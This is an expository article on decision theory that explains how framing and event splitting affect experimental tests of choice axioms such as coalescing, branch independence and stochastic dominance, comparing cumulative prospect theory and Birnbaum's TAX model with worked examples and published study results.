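# Reducing Framing Effects in Experimental Tests of Choice Axioms for Gambles

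## Gambles, axioms and the ways a description can change a choice

Theories of decision under risk rest on choice axioms, general rules such as "whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C". Psychologists and economists test these rules by asking people to choose between gambles, which are money prizes with stated probabilities, and looking for combinations of choices that violate a rule. But the same gamble can be correctly described in many ways, and changing only the description can change people's choices. Researchers call this a framing effect. An apparent violation may therefore result from the wording or layout and provide little evidence about the axiom.

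A gamble that pays $100 with probability .2 and $10 with probability .8 can be written as ($100, .2; $10, .8) or, equally correctly, as ($100, .1; $100, .1; $10, .8). Both describe drawing one ticket at random from an urn with 20 tickets marked $100 and 80 marked $10. The pair comes from *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory in gambles* (Birnbaum, 2004), which reports four studies with 3,440 participants. Several leading theories of choice entail that people will value the two descriptions equally. Birnbaum, a psychologist whose laboratory has produced much of the evidence on this question, has proposed a theory that entails that most people will find the second more attractive.

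### The axioms

In these experiments, a gamble is a list of money consequences with their probabilities. A branch is a probability-consequence pair listed separately in the description the participant sees. So ($100, .2; $10, .8) has two branches and ($100, .1; $100, .1; $10, .8) has three, though both give a .2 chance of $100 and a .8 chance of $10.

Transitivity, the rule quoted at the start, requires that a person who takes $45 for sure over a coin toss for $100 or nothing, and who takes the coin toss over $20, also takes $45 over $20. Consequence monotonicity requires that raising one prize, with everything else held fixed, makes a gamble better, so ($100, .2; $12, .8) must beat ($100, .2; $10, .8). People rarely choose the worse gamble when the improvement is easy to see. In *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998) included 12 check choices in which one gamble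 had either a better prize on one branch or a better chance of the better prize. Their participants picked the worse gamble between 4% and 5% of the time.

The opening example involves coalescing, the axiom that branches with the same consequence can be combined by adding their probabilities without changing the gamble's value. The two-branch description is the coalesced form, and the three-branch description is a split form. A gamble has only one fully coalesced form but unlimited split forms, since a .2 branch could be split into .15 and .05 as well as .1 and .1. Indifference is hard to observe in a choice, so experimenters usually test coalescing together with transitivity. If A′ differs from A only by splitting, and B′ differs from B only by splitting, the two axioms imply that anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer A′ to B′. A systematic reversal between the two choices is called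 an event-splitting effect.

Restricted branch independence concerns a branch that two gambles share. Consider

S = ($44, .1; $40, .1; $2, .8) and R = ($98, .1; $10, .1; $2, .8).

Both gambles contain an .8 chance of $2. The axiom requires that the preference between them stay the same if we replace the $2 in both with another amount, say $110. "Restricted" means that the number of branches and their probabilities stay fixed. This makes the condition weaker than the statistician Leonard Savage's "sure thing" axiom, because it does not assume coalescing.

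In that example the shared branch moved from the worst prize in each gamble to the best. Had we changed $2 to $5, it would have stayed the worst in both. Comonotonic branch independence covers only changes of this milder sort, which leave the rank order of the consequences as it was. The distinction matters because some theories let a prize's rank affect its weight, and those theories can break the general condition while respecting the comonotonic one. (Comonotonic branch independence, monotonicity, transitivity and coalescing together entail two further conditions, lower and upper cumulative independence.)

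The last property is stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if its chance of winning at least x is never lower, whatever x may be, and is higher for some x. The standard example is

I = ($96, .90; $14, .05; $12, .05) and J = ($96, .85; $90, .05; $12, .10).

Gamble I gives a better chance than gamble J of winning at least $96 (.90 against .85) and at least $14 (.95 against .90). Both give a .90 chance of at least $90, and both pay at least $12. Gamble I therefore dominates J, and a person who satisfies dominance chooses I. Yet when Birnbaum and Navarrete gave 100 undergraduates this choice, 73 chose J.

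Dominance in this pair follows from coalescing, monotonicity and transitivity. Both gambles can be built from ($96, .9; $12, .1). Splitting its lower branch in half and raising one half from $12 to $14 gives I. Splitting a .05 piece off its upper branch and lowering that piece from $96 to $90 gives J. By coalescing, the splits make no difference to preference. By monotonicity, I is better than the starting gamble and J is worse, so by transitivity I is better than J. Someone who truly prefers J therefore violates at least one of the three rules, but we can't tell which from the 73 choices alone.

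### Form, format and event framing

The word "framing" has referred to so many manipulations that using it can leave it unclear what an experiment varied. Birnbaum, Johnson and Longbottom (2008) separate three variables in *Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory with graphical displays of probability*, and the opening gamble can illustrate each.

Form is how the branches are split or coalesced. A .2 chance of $100, for example, can be shown as one branch or as two branches of .1 each. Format is how the display shows probabilities and consequences. The .2 might appear as a decimal, as a fifth of a pie chart, as "20 tickets", or as a list of 20 equally likely prizes with $100 printed four times. Event framing is how the random events are labelled. Suppose 20 red marbles pay $100 and 80 white ones pay $10. The other gamble's probabilities are the same whether its urn holds red and white marbles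 or blue and green ones, but reusing red and white encourages participants to compare the two gambles colour by colour.

A better-known framing effect comes from describing consequences as gains or losses. Most people take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. But if they are first given $100 on condition that they accept one of two losing gambles, most prefer an even chance of losing $100 or nothing to a sure loss of $60, even though the final positions are the same as in the first choice. The experiments on coalescing and dominance considered here mostly avoid this complication by using only gains.

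Experiments need to separate form from format and event framing because the rival theories disagree about which of these matter. Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory is set out below, assumed that form would not matter and expected format and event framing to matter a great deal. In Birnbaum's theory, form is the important variable. An experiment that changes two of these variables at once cannot decide between the theories. For example, David Harless concluded in 1992 that certain "regret" effects (choices swayed by comparing what each gamble would pay in the same event) depended on how the problem was displayed. But in his matrix display, the layouts that differed in how outcomes lined up also differed in whether a branch was split, while his text display kept the branches coalesced. Birnbaum and colleagues therefore attribute the result to form.

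### Four models of choice

Expected utility, which goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, values a gamble by weighting the utility of each consequence by its probability:

EU(G) = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)

Here u(x) is the subjective value of x dollars. If u rises more and more slowly as x increases, the formula explains why people take a sure $45 over a coin toss worth $50 on average. Splitting a branch makes no difference, since .1u($100) + .1u($100) is .2u($100). A shared branch adds the same amount to both gambles, so it doesn't affect which one is preferred. Expected utility satisfies every axiom in the list above.

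People do not always behave this way, as Maurice Allais argued in 1953. Many prefer ($2 million, .10; $0, .90) to ($1 million, .11; $0, .89), but prefer $1 million for certain to ($2 million, .10; $1 million, .89; $0, .01). The two problems differ only in a shared .89 chance, which pays nothing in the first and $1 million in the second. But one has to split the .90 chance of $0 and the certain $1 million to see that shared branch, so the paradox tests branch independence and coalescing at once. Birnbaum (2018) concludes in *Behavioral Models of Decision Making Under Risk* that nobody who satisfies transitivity, coalescing and restricted branch independence can show the Allais pattern, so a transitive theory that explains it must violate coalescing, branch independence or both. The three remaining models differ in which they violate.

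Original prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, proposed, replaces each probability by a decision weight. Its core, which Ward Edwards had used in the 1950s, is

PV(G) = Σ w(pᵢ) u(xᵢ)

where small probabilities typically get more weight than their size warrants and large ones less. With a curved w, two .1 branches need not weigh the same as one .2 branch, and coalescing can fail. Branch independence survives, because a shared branch still contributes the same amount to both sides.

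Taken literally, the equation can rank ($100, .01; $99, .01; $98, .98) above ($102, .5; $101, .5), although the worst prize in the second gamble is better than the best prize in the first. If w is the weighting curve given below for cumulative prospect theory, the weights total about .98 in the first gamble and only .84 in the second. Kahneman and Tversky dealt with such cases by supposing that people edit gambles before evaluating them. Two of the editing rules matter here. Combination merges branches with identical consequences. EconPort's *The editing and evaluation phases* gives the example of (200, .25; 200, .25) becoming (200, .5). Cancellation deletes whatever the two gambles have in common.

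Kahneman later wrote that "most decision makers will spontaneously transform" a split gamble into its coalesced form. If they do, the opening question is easy to answer. But the editing rule of combination makes choices satisfy coalescing, and the rule of cancellation makes them satisfy branch independence, so a decision maker who always applied both would never show the Allais paradox, which prospect theory was meant to explain. Critics therefore often test the theory's equation without the editing rules, called "stripped" prospect theory, and test the rules separately.

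Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) removes the need for most of this editing. For gambles on gains it coincides with rank-dependent utility, a family of models that economists and psychologists had developed in the 1980s. List the consequences from best to worst, and let Pᵢ be the probability of winning xᵢ or more, with P₀ = 0. Then

CPT(G) = Σ u(xᵢ) [W(Pᵢ) − W(Pᵢ₋₁)]

The function W rises from 0 to 1. Each branch gets the increase in W that it brings about as we move down the list. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) used

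W(P) = P^γ / [P^γ + (1 − P)^γ]^(1/γ), with γ = .61 and u(x) = x^.88.

This curve is steep near 0 and near 1 and flatter in between, so the best and worst consequences get extra weight and the middle ones get less.

CPT must satisfy coalescing. Two adjacent branches with the same prize might, for example, get the weights W(p) − W(0) and W(p + q) − W(p). When these are added, the W(p) terms cancel, leaving the weight of a single branch with probability p + q, whatever W and u are. Marley and Luce (2005), in *Independence Properties Vis-à-Vis Several Utility Representations*, treat coalescing as a defining property of rank-dependent utility, so a genuine violation would be evidence against the whole family of models, not just one set of parameters. CPT instead explains the Allais paradox through violations of restricted branch independence, because changing a shared branch from worst to best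 changes the weights of the other branches. Tversky and Kahneman did keep a framing phase before the valuation phase, though they conceded that no formal theory of it existed. A defender could add cancellation to that phase, but CPT would then satisfy branch independence too and lose its explanation of the paradox.

Birnbaum's transfer of attention exchange (TAX) model starts from a different intuition, that people attend more to the bad outcomes of a gamble than to the good ones. Every branch first receives a weight t(p) that depends on its probability. Each branch then gives up a fixed share of that weight to every branch with a lower consequence. The gamble's value is the weighted average that results. For two branches, with x₁ the better prize,

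TAX(G) = [a u(x₁) + b u(x₂)] / (a + b)

a = t(p₁) − δt(p₁)/3
b = t(p₂) + δt(p₁)/3

and for three branches the weights, from best prize to worst, are

A = t(p₁) − 2δt(p₁)/4
B = t(p₂) − δt(p₂)/4 + δt(p₁)/4
C = t(p₃) + δt(p₁)/4 + δt(p₂)/4.

With n branches, the share of weight that passes from one branch to each lower one is δ/(n + 1). The published or "prior" parameters are t(p) = p^.7, δ = 1 and u(x) = x. Under these parameters, an even chance of $100 or nothing has a weight of 1/3 on the $100 and 2/3 on the nothing, for a value of about $33. Linear utility is a simplification that works tolerably for prizes under $150. When Birnbaum and his co-workers fitted the model to individuals, the median exponent of the utility function was .61 in one experiment and .41 in another.

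TAX assigns weights to the branches as they are described, so it can violate coalescing, and with it stochastic dominance. It can also violate restricted branch independence, but not the comonotonic version, because the weights stay the same as long as the ranks do. Without editing rules, all the formulas discussed here are transitive and satisfy consequence monotonicity, so the tests that distinguish them concern the remaining properties.

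| Model | Coalescing | Restricted branch independence | Comonotonic branch independence | Stochastic dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | must hold | must hold | must hold | must hold |
| Original prospect theory, without editing | can fail | must hold | must hold | can fail |
| Original prospect theory, with editing | must hold | must hold | must hold | must hold |
| CPT | must hold | can fail | must hold | must hold |
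| TAX | can fail | can fail | must hold | can fail |

A model that permits more violations is easier to reconcile with data, and TAX permits the most. Marley and Luce proved that the general form of TAX, in which the transfers between branches may take any size, can represent every model that values a gamble by a rank-affected weighted average, so few results could contradict it. The special version with a single δ is easier to test, because its parameters were fixed on earlier data and it makes definite predictions for new choices. Kellen (2020) lists TAX as one of two proposed alternatives to CPT, which has kept its standing despite a growing number of choice paradoxes that contradict it.

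### The opening example in numbers

For ($100, .2; $10, .8), the CPT weight of the $100 branch is W(.2) = .261, and the $10 branch takes the remaining .739. With u($100) = 57.5 and u($10) = 7.6, the utility of the gamble is 20.6. In the split form the two $100 branches get weights of .186 and .075. These add to .261 again, and the utility is again 20.6. (Birnbaum's 2004 paper also prints another weighting function, cP^γ / [cP^γ + (1 − P)^γ], with c = .724. It gives 19.4 in place of 20.6, but 19.4 for both forms.)

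TAX gives the two descriptions different values. In the coalesced form, t(.2) = .324 and t(.8) = .855. A third of the first weight moves to the $10 branch, leaving .216 on $100 and .963 on $10. As shares of the total, these are .183 and .817, so the value is about 26.5. In the split form, each $100 branch starts with t(.1) = .200, and together they start with .399, compared with .324 for the single branch. After the transfers, their joint share is .239 and the value rises to about 31.5. Splitting the $10 branch instead, as in ($100, .2; $10, .4; $10, .4), lowers the value to about 20.6, which coincidentally matches the CPT figure.

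The CPT and TAX values are on different scales, so they are not directly comparable. TAX with u(x) = x gives values in dollars, whereas a CPT utility of 20.6 corresponds to about $31 in cash. However, the models predict different choices. If offered $29 for sure instead of the gamble, a person who followed TAX would take the $29 when the gamble was in coalesced form but keep the gamble when it was in split form. A person who followed CPT would keep the gamble in both cases.

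Reproducing the TAX values from the 2004 paper depends on reading one subscript in its general equation correctly. The equation subtracts a sum from each branch's weight, with j running over the lower-ranked branches, but the term inside the sum is t(pᵢ), the branch's own weight, not t(pⱼ). Each branch therefore loses a share of its own weight to every branch below it. Gambles I and J can be used to check this. For I = ($96, .90; $14, .05; $12, .05), the starting weights are .929, .123 and .123. After the transfers they are .464, .324 and .386, and the weighted average of the prizes is 45.8, the published value. For J = ($96, .85; $90, .05; $12, .10), the final weights are .446, .315 and .453, and the value is 63.1, also as published. Reading the subscript as j gives about 78.7 for gamble I, and the weights then add to 1.34 times the correct total, so the result is no longer an average.

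With the correct subscript, TAX values J, the dominated gamble, more than $17 above I. The $90 in J and the $14 in I are on branches of equal probability and rank, and each carries about a quarter of its gamble's total weight, though its probability is only .05. CPT favors I, with a cash equivalent of $70.27 against $69.73 for J. The difference is small, but CPT would favor I under any weighting function and any increasing utility function.

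## Building choice pairs that test branch and cumulative independence

Most of the work in testing an axiom comes before anyone makes a choice. The experimenter works out which combinations of answers would break the rule, then looks for prizes and probabilities at which the rival models predict different combinations. The pair of gambles used earlier to define restricted branch independence is enough to show how this goes. With the branches listed from worst prize to best, it is

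S = ($2, .8; $40, .1; $44, .1) and R = ($2, .8; $10, .1; $98, .1).

S is the safer gamble, with two middling prizes where R has a poor one and a large one. Changing the shared $2 to $110 gives

S′ = ($40, .1; $44, .1; $110, .8) and R′ = ($10, .1; $98, .1; $110, .8).

Someone who satisfies restricted branch independence chooses either S and S′ or R and R′. Choosing S and R′ (the SR′ pattern) or R and S′ (the RS′ pattern) violates it. Careless answers also produce both patterns, but if carelessness were the only cause, and equally common in the two choices, SR′ and RS′ would occur about equally often. An excess of one pattern over the other therefore counts against the axiom, and the models make different predictions about which pattern will be more common.

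### Two more conditions from the same numbers

The cumulative independence conditions, which Birnbaum derived in 1997, connect each of these three-branch choices to a choice between two-branch gambles. In the derivations, ≻ means that the person prefers the gamble on the left. Suppose someone prefers S to R:

($2, .8; $40, .1; $44, .1) ≻ ($2, .8; $10, .1; $98, .1)

1. By comonotonic branch independence, we can raise the shared $2 to $10. It is still the worst prize in S and ties for worst in R, so the preference must stay: ($10, .8; $40, .1; $44, .1) ≻ ($10, .8; $10, .1; $98, .1).
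2. By monotonicity, raising the $40 to $44 improves the gamble on the left: ($10, .8; $44, .1; $44, .1) ≻ ($10, .8; $40, .1; $44, .1).
3. By transitivity, the improved gamble also beats the one on the right of line 1: ($10, .8; $44, .1; $44, .1) ≻ ($10, .8; $10, .1; $98, .1).
4. By coalescing, we can merge the two $44 branches on the left and the two $10 branches on the right: ($10, .8; $44, .2) ≻ ($10, .9; $98, .1).

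The last two gambles are S″ and R″. Under lower cumulative independence, anyone who prefers S to R must also prefer S″ to R″.

The upper condition starts from the other pair. Suppose someone prefers R′ to S′:

($10, .1; $98, .1; $110, .8) ≻ ($40, .1; $44, .1; $110, .8)

1. By comonotonic branch independence, we can lower the shared $110 to $98, which leaves it at the top of both gambles: ($10, .1; $98, .1; $98, .8) ≻ ($40, .1; $44, .1; $98, .8).
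2. By monotonicity, lowering the $44 to $40 makes the less preferred gamble worse still: ($40, .1; $44, .1; $98, .8) ≻ ($40, .1; $40, .1; $98, .8).
3. By transitivity, ($10, .1; $98, .1; $98, .8) ≻ ($40, .1; $40, .1; $98, .8).
4. By coalescing, ($10, .1; $98, .9) ≻ ($40, .2; $98, .8).

These are R‴ and S‴, and whoever prefers R′ to S′ must prefer R‴ to S‴. Birnbaum and Navarrete state both conditions for any prizes with 0 < z < x′ < x < y < y′ < z′ and any probabilities p, q and r that add to 1:

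Lower cumulative independence requires that if (z, r; x, p; y, q) ≻ (z, r; x′, p; y′, q), then (x′, r; y, p + q) ≻ (x′, r + p; y′, q).

Under upper cumulative independence, if (x′, p; y′, q; z′, r) ≻ (x, p; y, q; z′, r), then (x′, p; y′, q + r) ≻ (x, p + q; y′, r).

Unlike branch independence, these conditions are violated by switches in only one direction. The safe gamble improves from S to S″ because $40 becomes $44. A person who first chose R can therefore switch to S″ without violating the lower condition (RS″), but a switch from S to R″ violates it (SR″). For the upper condition, R′S‴ is the violation and S′R‴ is permitted. Comparing how often the two kinds of switch occur is therefore a lenient test of the axioms, because if the axioms hold, real changes of preference can add to the permitted switches but not to the violations.

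Each derivation uses four assumptions, so a violation means that at least one is false. Without editing rules, the models set out above all satisfy three of these assumptions, so only those that violate the fourth, coalescing, can violate cumulative independence.

### What the models predict for these gambles

The researchers who designed these tests started with the rank-affected multiplicative (RAM) model, an older relative of TAX that also values a gamble by a weighted average of its prizes. In RAM, the weight of a branch with probability p is p^.6 multiplied by a constant for its rank. For three-branch gambles, Birnbaum and McIntosh (1996), in *Violations of Branch Independence in Choices between Gambles*, estimated these constants as .51 for the worst prize, .33 for the middle one and .16 for the best. For two-branch gambles, they are .63 and .37. Birnbaum and Navarrete published the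 RAM values below, which use these parameters, together with the cash equivalents from CPT. The TAX values are calculated from its prior parameters.

| Choice | RAM | TAX | CPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| S or R | $10.50 or $9.94 | $11.38 or $10.91 | $11.35 or $17.57 |
| S′ or R′ | $68.86 or $70.66 | $65.03 or $69.59 | $82.01 or $77.72 |
| S″ or R″ | $17.01 or $22.12 | $16.23 or $20.37 | $18.27 or $24.52 |
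| S‴ or R‴ | $73.54 or $70.76 | $68.04 or $58.29 | $74.52 or $70.72 |

RAM and TAX both predict S, R′, R″ and S‴, which violates branch independence in the SR′ direction and both cumulative independence conditions. CPT predicts R, S′, R″ and S‴, which violates branch independence in the opposite direction and satisfies both cumulative independence conditions. A different weighting function could reverse CPT's prediction for branch independence, but CPT satisfies cumulative independence with any weighting and utility functions.

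### A recipe for violations of dominance

Birnbaum proposed the recipe for dominance violations in the same 1997 chapter. It generalizes the construction of gambles I and J above: start with a likely good prize and an unlikely poor one, here ($12, .1; $96, .9), then split the lower branch and improve one part, or split the upper branch and worsen one part. With the branches listed from worst prize to best, I and J become

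G+ = ($12, .05; $14, .05; $96, .90) and G− = ($12, .10; $90, .05; $96, .85),

where the plus sign marks the better gamble. G+ nevertheless has two poor branches and one good one, and G− has the reverse.

Under RAM, the starting gamble is worth $70.00. Splitting its lower branch without changing any prize lowers its value to $55.60, because two small branches together carry more weight than one branch of the same total probability. Increasing the prize on one of these branches to $14 raises the value only to $56.99. G− is worth $63.23, so the model predicts that people will choose it.

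The recipe works for other numbers as long as the raised low prize stays below the lowered high prize. Birnbaum and Navarrete made three more pairs this way, including ($6, .02; $8, .03; $99, .95) against ($6, .05; $91, .03; $99, .92). The better gamble in each pair has an expected value only 15 to 40 cents higher, so choosing the worse one costs little. A person with no idea which gamble was better should choose the worse one about half the time, so a rate well above half would need another explanation.

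### Choosing prizes at which the models disagree

A short calculation shows why the prizes in S and R have to be chosen with care. S and R share their worst branch, so it contributes the same amount to both in any model whose weights depend only on rank and probability. On the middle branch, S pays $30 more than R ($40 against $10). On the best branch it pays $54 less ($44 against $98). If w_L, w_M and w_H are the weights of the lowest, middle and highest branches, a person prefers S when

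w_M / w_H > [u($98) − u($44)] / [u($40) − u($10)].

With u(x) = x, the right-hand side is 54/30, or 1.8. In S′ and R′ the shared branch is at the top, and the same trade now takes place between the lowest and middle branches. The person prefers R′ when w_L / w_M is below 1.8. The SR′ pattern therefore needs weights whose ratios fall on either side of 1.8:

w_L / w_M < 1.8 < w_M / w_H.

The two weight ratios come from different choices, since the .8 branch is at the bottom in one and at the top in the other. Under TAX, w_M / w_H is 2.0 in the first choice and w_L / w_M is 1.27 in the second. The first ratio is above 1.8 and the second is below it, which gives SR′. CPT's slightly curved utility function changes the 1.8 to 1.58. Its weight ratios are .40 and 2.76, so the first is below 1.58 and the second is above it, which gives RS′.

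Replacing ($40, $44) with ($52, $56) lowers the ratio of prize differences to 42/42, or 1, and someone who follows TAX then chooses the safe gamble both times. Replacing it with ($30, $34) raises the ratio to 3.2, and the same person chooses the risky gamble both times. An experiment that used only these replacement prizes would find no violations even if every participant followed TAX. The range of prizes that produces a violation can be narrow. *Calculates Preference Patterns in Tests of Restricted Branch Independence (RBI)*, an online calculator for designing such tests, includes a series of eight safe gambles, with prizes rising from ($15, $20) to ($50, $55) against a risky ($5, $95). TAX with its prior parameters predicts a violation only for ($35, $40).

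People's parameters differ, so no single choice pair suits everyone. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, consider a risky gamble whose two distinctive prizes are $96 and $4. For a person with linear utility and the usual TAX weights, safe prizes of $44 and $40 produce a violation. For a more risk-averse person with the same weights but u(x) = x^.6, those prizes give a ratio of utility differences of .84, and the person chooses the safe gamble in both choices. Lowering the safe prizes to $31 and $27 raises the ratio to about 1.55 and produces the violation.

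In an earlier test with the $44 and $40 version, 32 of 124 undergraduates showed SR′ and only 13 showed RS′. The other 79 did not switch, and a single pair cannot show whether they satisfy the axiom or would have needed different prizes to violate it. A graded series addresses this by keeping the risky gamble nearly constant and moving the safe prizes in steps from clearly attractive to clearly unattractive, so that each person is close to indifferent between the two gambles at some step. Birnbaum and Bahra gave series of eight and nine steps repeatedly to 102 students. Ninety showed more SR′ than RS′ switches, and only four showed the reverse.

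### Three equally likely prizes

The graded series goes back to Birnbaum and McIntosh, who used the simplest gambles with a middle prize. Each gamble was a container with three slips of paper, one of which determined the prize. Because the slips were equally likely, only rank could make the weights differ. TAX weights the lowest, middle and highest prizes 3:2:1. CPT gives them weights of .487, .177 and .336, so the middle prize counts least.

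The study had 36 critical choices, which combined six graded pairs with six values of the shared prize ($2, $5, $33, $42, $108 and $136). The experimenters worried that students would notice the shared prize and learn to ignore it, in line with the editing rule of cancellation, so they mixed in 48 choices in which all six prizes differed and never presented two critical choices in a row. In the first experiment, 106 undergraduates chose a gamble and wrote down how much they would pay to have it instead of the other. In the second, 48 others rated the strength of their preference on a scale.

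The table gives the ratio of utility differences for each pair and the percentage of the first group who chose the safer gamble.

| Safe and risky prizes | Ratio if u(x) = x | Ratio if u(x) = √x | Safe choices, shared $2 | Safe choices, shared $136 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50, $54 and $12, $96 | 1.11 | .68 | 83% | 63% |
| $45, $49 and $11, $97 | 1.41 | .84 | 70% | 52% |
| $40, $44 and $10, $98 | 1.80 | 1.03 | 65% | 49% |
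| $35, $39 and $12, $96 | 2.48 | 1.45 | 61% | 37% |
| $30, $34 and $11, $97 | 3.32 | 1.86 | 51% | 37% |
| $25, $29 and $10, $98 | 4.60 | 2.46 | 37% | 16% |

With weights of 3:2:1, a violation requires a ratio between 1.5 and 2. Only the third row meets this condition for a person with linear utility, and only the fifth for a person whose utility is the square root of the prize. CPT predicts violations in the first four rows, with safe choices becoming more common as the shared prize rises, but they became less common in every row. In the third row, 25 students switched from safe to risky when the shared prize went from $2 to $136, and 8 switched the other way. In the second experiment, 21 switched from safe to risky and 1 switched the other way.

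The result also held for most students individually. For each of the 106 students in the first group, Birnbaum and McIntosh examined 12 comparisons between a low and a high shared prize. Sixty-six students switched more often in the SR′ direction, 18 switched more often in the RS′ direction, 9 switched equally often in both and 13 never switched. The graded series let the experimenters rule out a simple rule that would produce a similar pattern, which is to always choose the gamble with the higher middle prize. Someone following that rule would violate branch independence in all six rows, and their choices would not depend on whether the safe prizes were $54 and $50 or $29 and $25. But the percentages fall steeply down the table, and Birnbaum and McIntosh found no subgroup whose choices fitted the rule.

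The same data also test comonotonic branch independence, because raising the shared prize from $2 to $5, or from $108 to $136, does not change the rank of any prize. None of these comparisons showed a significant imbalance. But the changes were much smaller than the jump from $2 to $136, and Birnbaum and McIntosh say they did not test the property strenuously. The cumulative conditions depend on this property, so the weak test limits what a violation of those conditions can prove.

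Two years earlier, Wakker, Erev and Weber (1994), in *Comonotonic Independence*, had found little sign of violations. Birnbaum and McIntosh offer two reasons. First, every choice in the earlier study had a shared branch, which may have taught people to cancel it. Second, the gambles in each choice had equal expected values, which fixes the critical ratio at 1 when there are three equally likely prizes and utility is linear. Only someone who gave the middle prize the most weight or the least would then violate the axiom. The second reason is awkward for CPT, which gives the middle prize the least weight and so predicts violations in exactly these choices. The first reason has since become less convincing, because students in one of Birnbaum and Bahra's two studies still produced the SR′ pattern when most of the choices in a block had a shared branch, which would have made cancelling easy.

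### Testing all the conditions on the same people

Birnbaum and Navarrete combined these tests in one booklet. Before collecting data, they chose gambles for which RAM, using previously published weights, predicted violations of all the conditions.

Each student made 108 choices on branch and cumulative independence, drawn from 27 sets of prizes and probabilities with four choices per set: S or R, S′ or R′, S″ or R″, and S‴ or R‴. The choice between S and R was used in two tests, one with S′ and R′ and the other with S″ and R″. The shared branch had a probability of .5, .6 or .8, and the safe prizes ran in steps from $25 and $29 up to $61 and $65. Four other choices followed the dominance recipe, 12 were check trials in which one gamble was plainly better, and 10 were unmarked warm-ups, for a total of 134. The booklet showed probabilities as decimals above the prizes, and students were asked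 to imagine a can of 100 slips. They circled the gamble they preferred and wrote down what they would pay to play it instead of the other.

A methods supplement, *Additional details for Birnbaum and Navarrete Paper*, reports that the experimenters dealt with misunderstanding by reviewing ten practice choices with each student and asking about any plainly wrong answer. Some students had circled the prizes they hoped to win instead of the gamble they would choose. The analysis covers 100 undergraduates and excludes 12 others: five who ran out of time, three who skipped a few items, and four who failed more than two of the check trials. Every model under test makes the same prediction for the check trials, so excluding the last four students does not favor any model. Birnbaum and Navarrete also gave a shorter booklet with no check trials to 38 more students and excluded nobody. The rate of dominance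 violations in this group was 67.1%, close to the rate in the main group.

That main rate was 70%, compared with 4% on the check trials. The students chose the dominated gamble 73, 61, 73 and 73 times out of 100 in the four pairs. Forty-one students chose it all four times, compared with about six expected if they had chosen at random, and nine never chose it. The students also offered an average of $7.98 more for the dominated gamble than for the better one. RAM had predicted the direction of the difference in all four pairs, but not the relative sizes. Its largest predicted difference, $6.87, was for the pair where the students' offers differed least, by $2.70.

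Inattention is unlikely to explain the difference between 70% and 4%, since the same people in the same hour almost always recognized the better gamble when the two differed in a single prize or in the chance of a better one. A lack of financial incentives does not seem to explain it either. Birnbaum later gave 31 students 14 choices on a single sheet, with a chance to play one of them for up to $220, and the violation rate was 76%.

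Violations of the other conditions were less common and appear as an imbalance between two kinds of switch. For lower cumulative independence, the students made 662 switches of the forbidden kind (SR″) and 426 of the permitted kind (RS″). For upper cumulative independence, the corresponding numbers were 678 (R′S‴) and 293 (S′R‴). For branch independence, where both kinds break the axiom, 579 switches were SR′ and 315 were RS′. Each total is out of 2,700 pairs of choices, so in most pairs the students did not switch. The following totals add up the published counts by probability, with the switches that RAM predicted listed first.

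| Probabilities of shared, lower and higher branch | Lower cumulative independence | Upper cumulative independence | Branch independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| .5, .25, .25 | 134 to 108 | 160 to 58 | 123 to 72 |
| .8, .1, .1 | 186 to 81 | 188 to 57 | 159 to 65 |
| .6, .3, .1 | 118 to 141 | 184 to 77 | 133 to 75 |
| .6, .1, .3 | 224 to 96 | 146 to 101 | 164 to 103 |

The predicted switches are more common than the opposite switches in 11 of the 12 cells. The exception is lower cumulative independence with probabilities of .6, .3 and .1. In that set, S″ offers a .4 chance of its larger prize and R″ only a .1 chance. Students chose S″ about two-thirds of the time, which limited how often SR″ could occur. The worked example with $40 and $44 belongs to the .8 set. In that set, 31 students showed SR″ and 12 showed RS″ for lower cumulative independence, 34 showed R′S‴ and 8 showed S′R‴ for upper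 cumulative independence, and 26 showed SR′ and 10 showed RS′ for branch independence.

Counting people gives a similar result. Sixty-four students had more violations of the lower condition than permitted switches, and 29 had fewer. For the upper condition, the numbers were 67 and 22. Sixty-five students had more SR′ than RS′ switches, and 24 had fewer. Only two of the 100 had data that agreed, on balance, with dominance and both cumulative conditions. Interpreting these counts still requires assuming that errors are equally likely in the choices being compared. Checking that assumption requires giving each person the same choice more than once.

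### What the pattern rules out

The branch independence results contradict expected utility and original prospect theory, which allow no systematic switching. They also contradict the rule that people cancel whatever two gambles share. CPT allows the switching but predicts the wrong direction with its published weighting function. That alone would be a small problem, because CPT predicts SR′ if γ is above 1 instead of .61.

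Tests of cumulative independence rule out this defense of CPT, because the three-branch choices call for a weighting function that favors middle prizes, whereas the two-branch choices fit the original one, which favors extremes. Birnbaum and Navarrete let CPT use both by fitting ten parameters per student, with separate values for two-branch and three-branch choices. The median γ was .83 for two branches and 1.18 for three. Even so, this version predicted dominance violations in only 22% to 33% of choices, since no weighting function allows CPT to predict them in more than half. TAX, with five parameters, gave 68% to 73%. The TAX figures come from a fit that included the four choices that tested dominance, so they show that the model can accommodate the violations, not that it can predict them.

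Results that agree with TAX can also be consistent with other models. Marley and Luce worked out what five models imply for a series of such properties. They concluded that the data strongly contradict rank-dependent utility but do not clearly favor either TAX or gains decomposition utility, a model that breaks a gamble with many branches into a chain of two-branch gambles.

If the violations are real, one of the assumptions in the derivations must be false. Birnbaum and Navarrete argue, partly by elimination, that it is coalescing. The check trials make a failure of monotonicity unlikely, but a failure of transitivity is harder to rule out. Birnbaum, Patton and Lott gave 110 new students choices between G+, G− and the starting gamble from which both are derived. In about a third of the cases where a student preferred G− to G+, the same student also preferred G+ to the starting gamble and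 the starting gamble to G−, which is an intransitive cycle. In the other two-thirds, the student also violated dominance in at least one of the simpler choices, so the preferences stayed transitive. Perhaps some people notice dominance only when the comparison is easy. In *Risky decision making*, Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016) used the same three gambles again to test whether such cycles are genuine preferences or errors.

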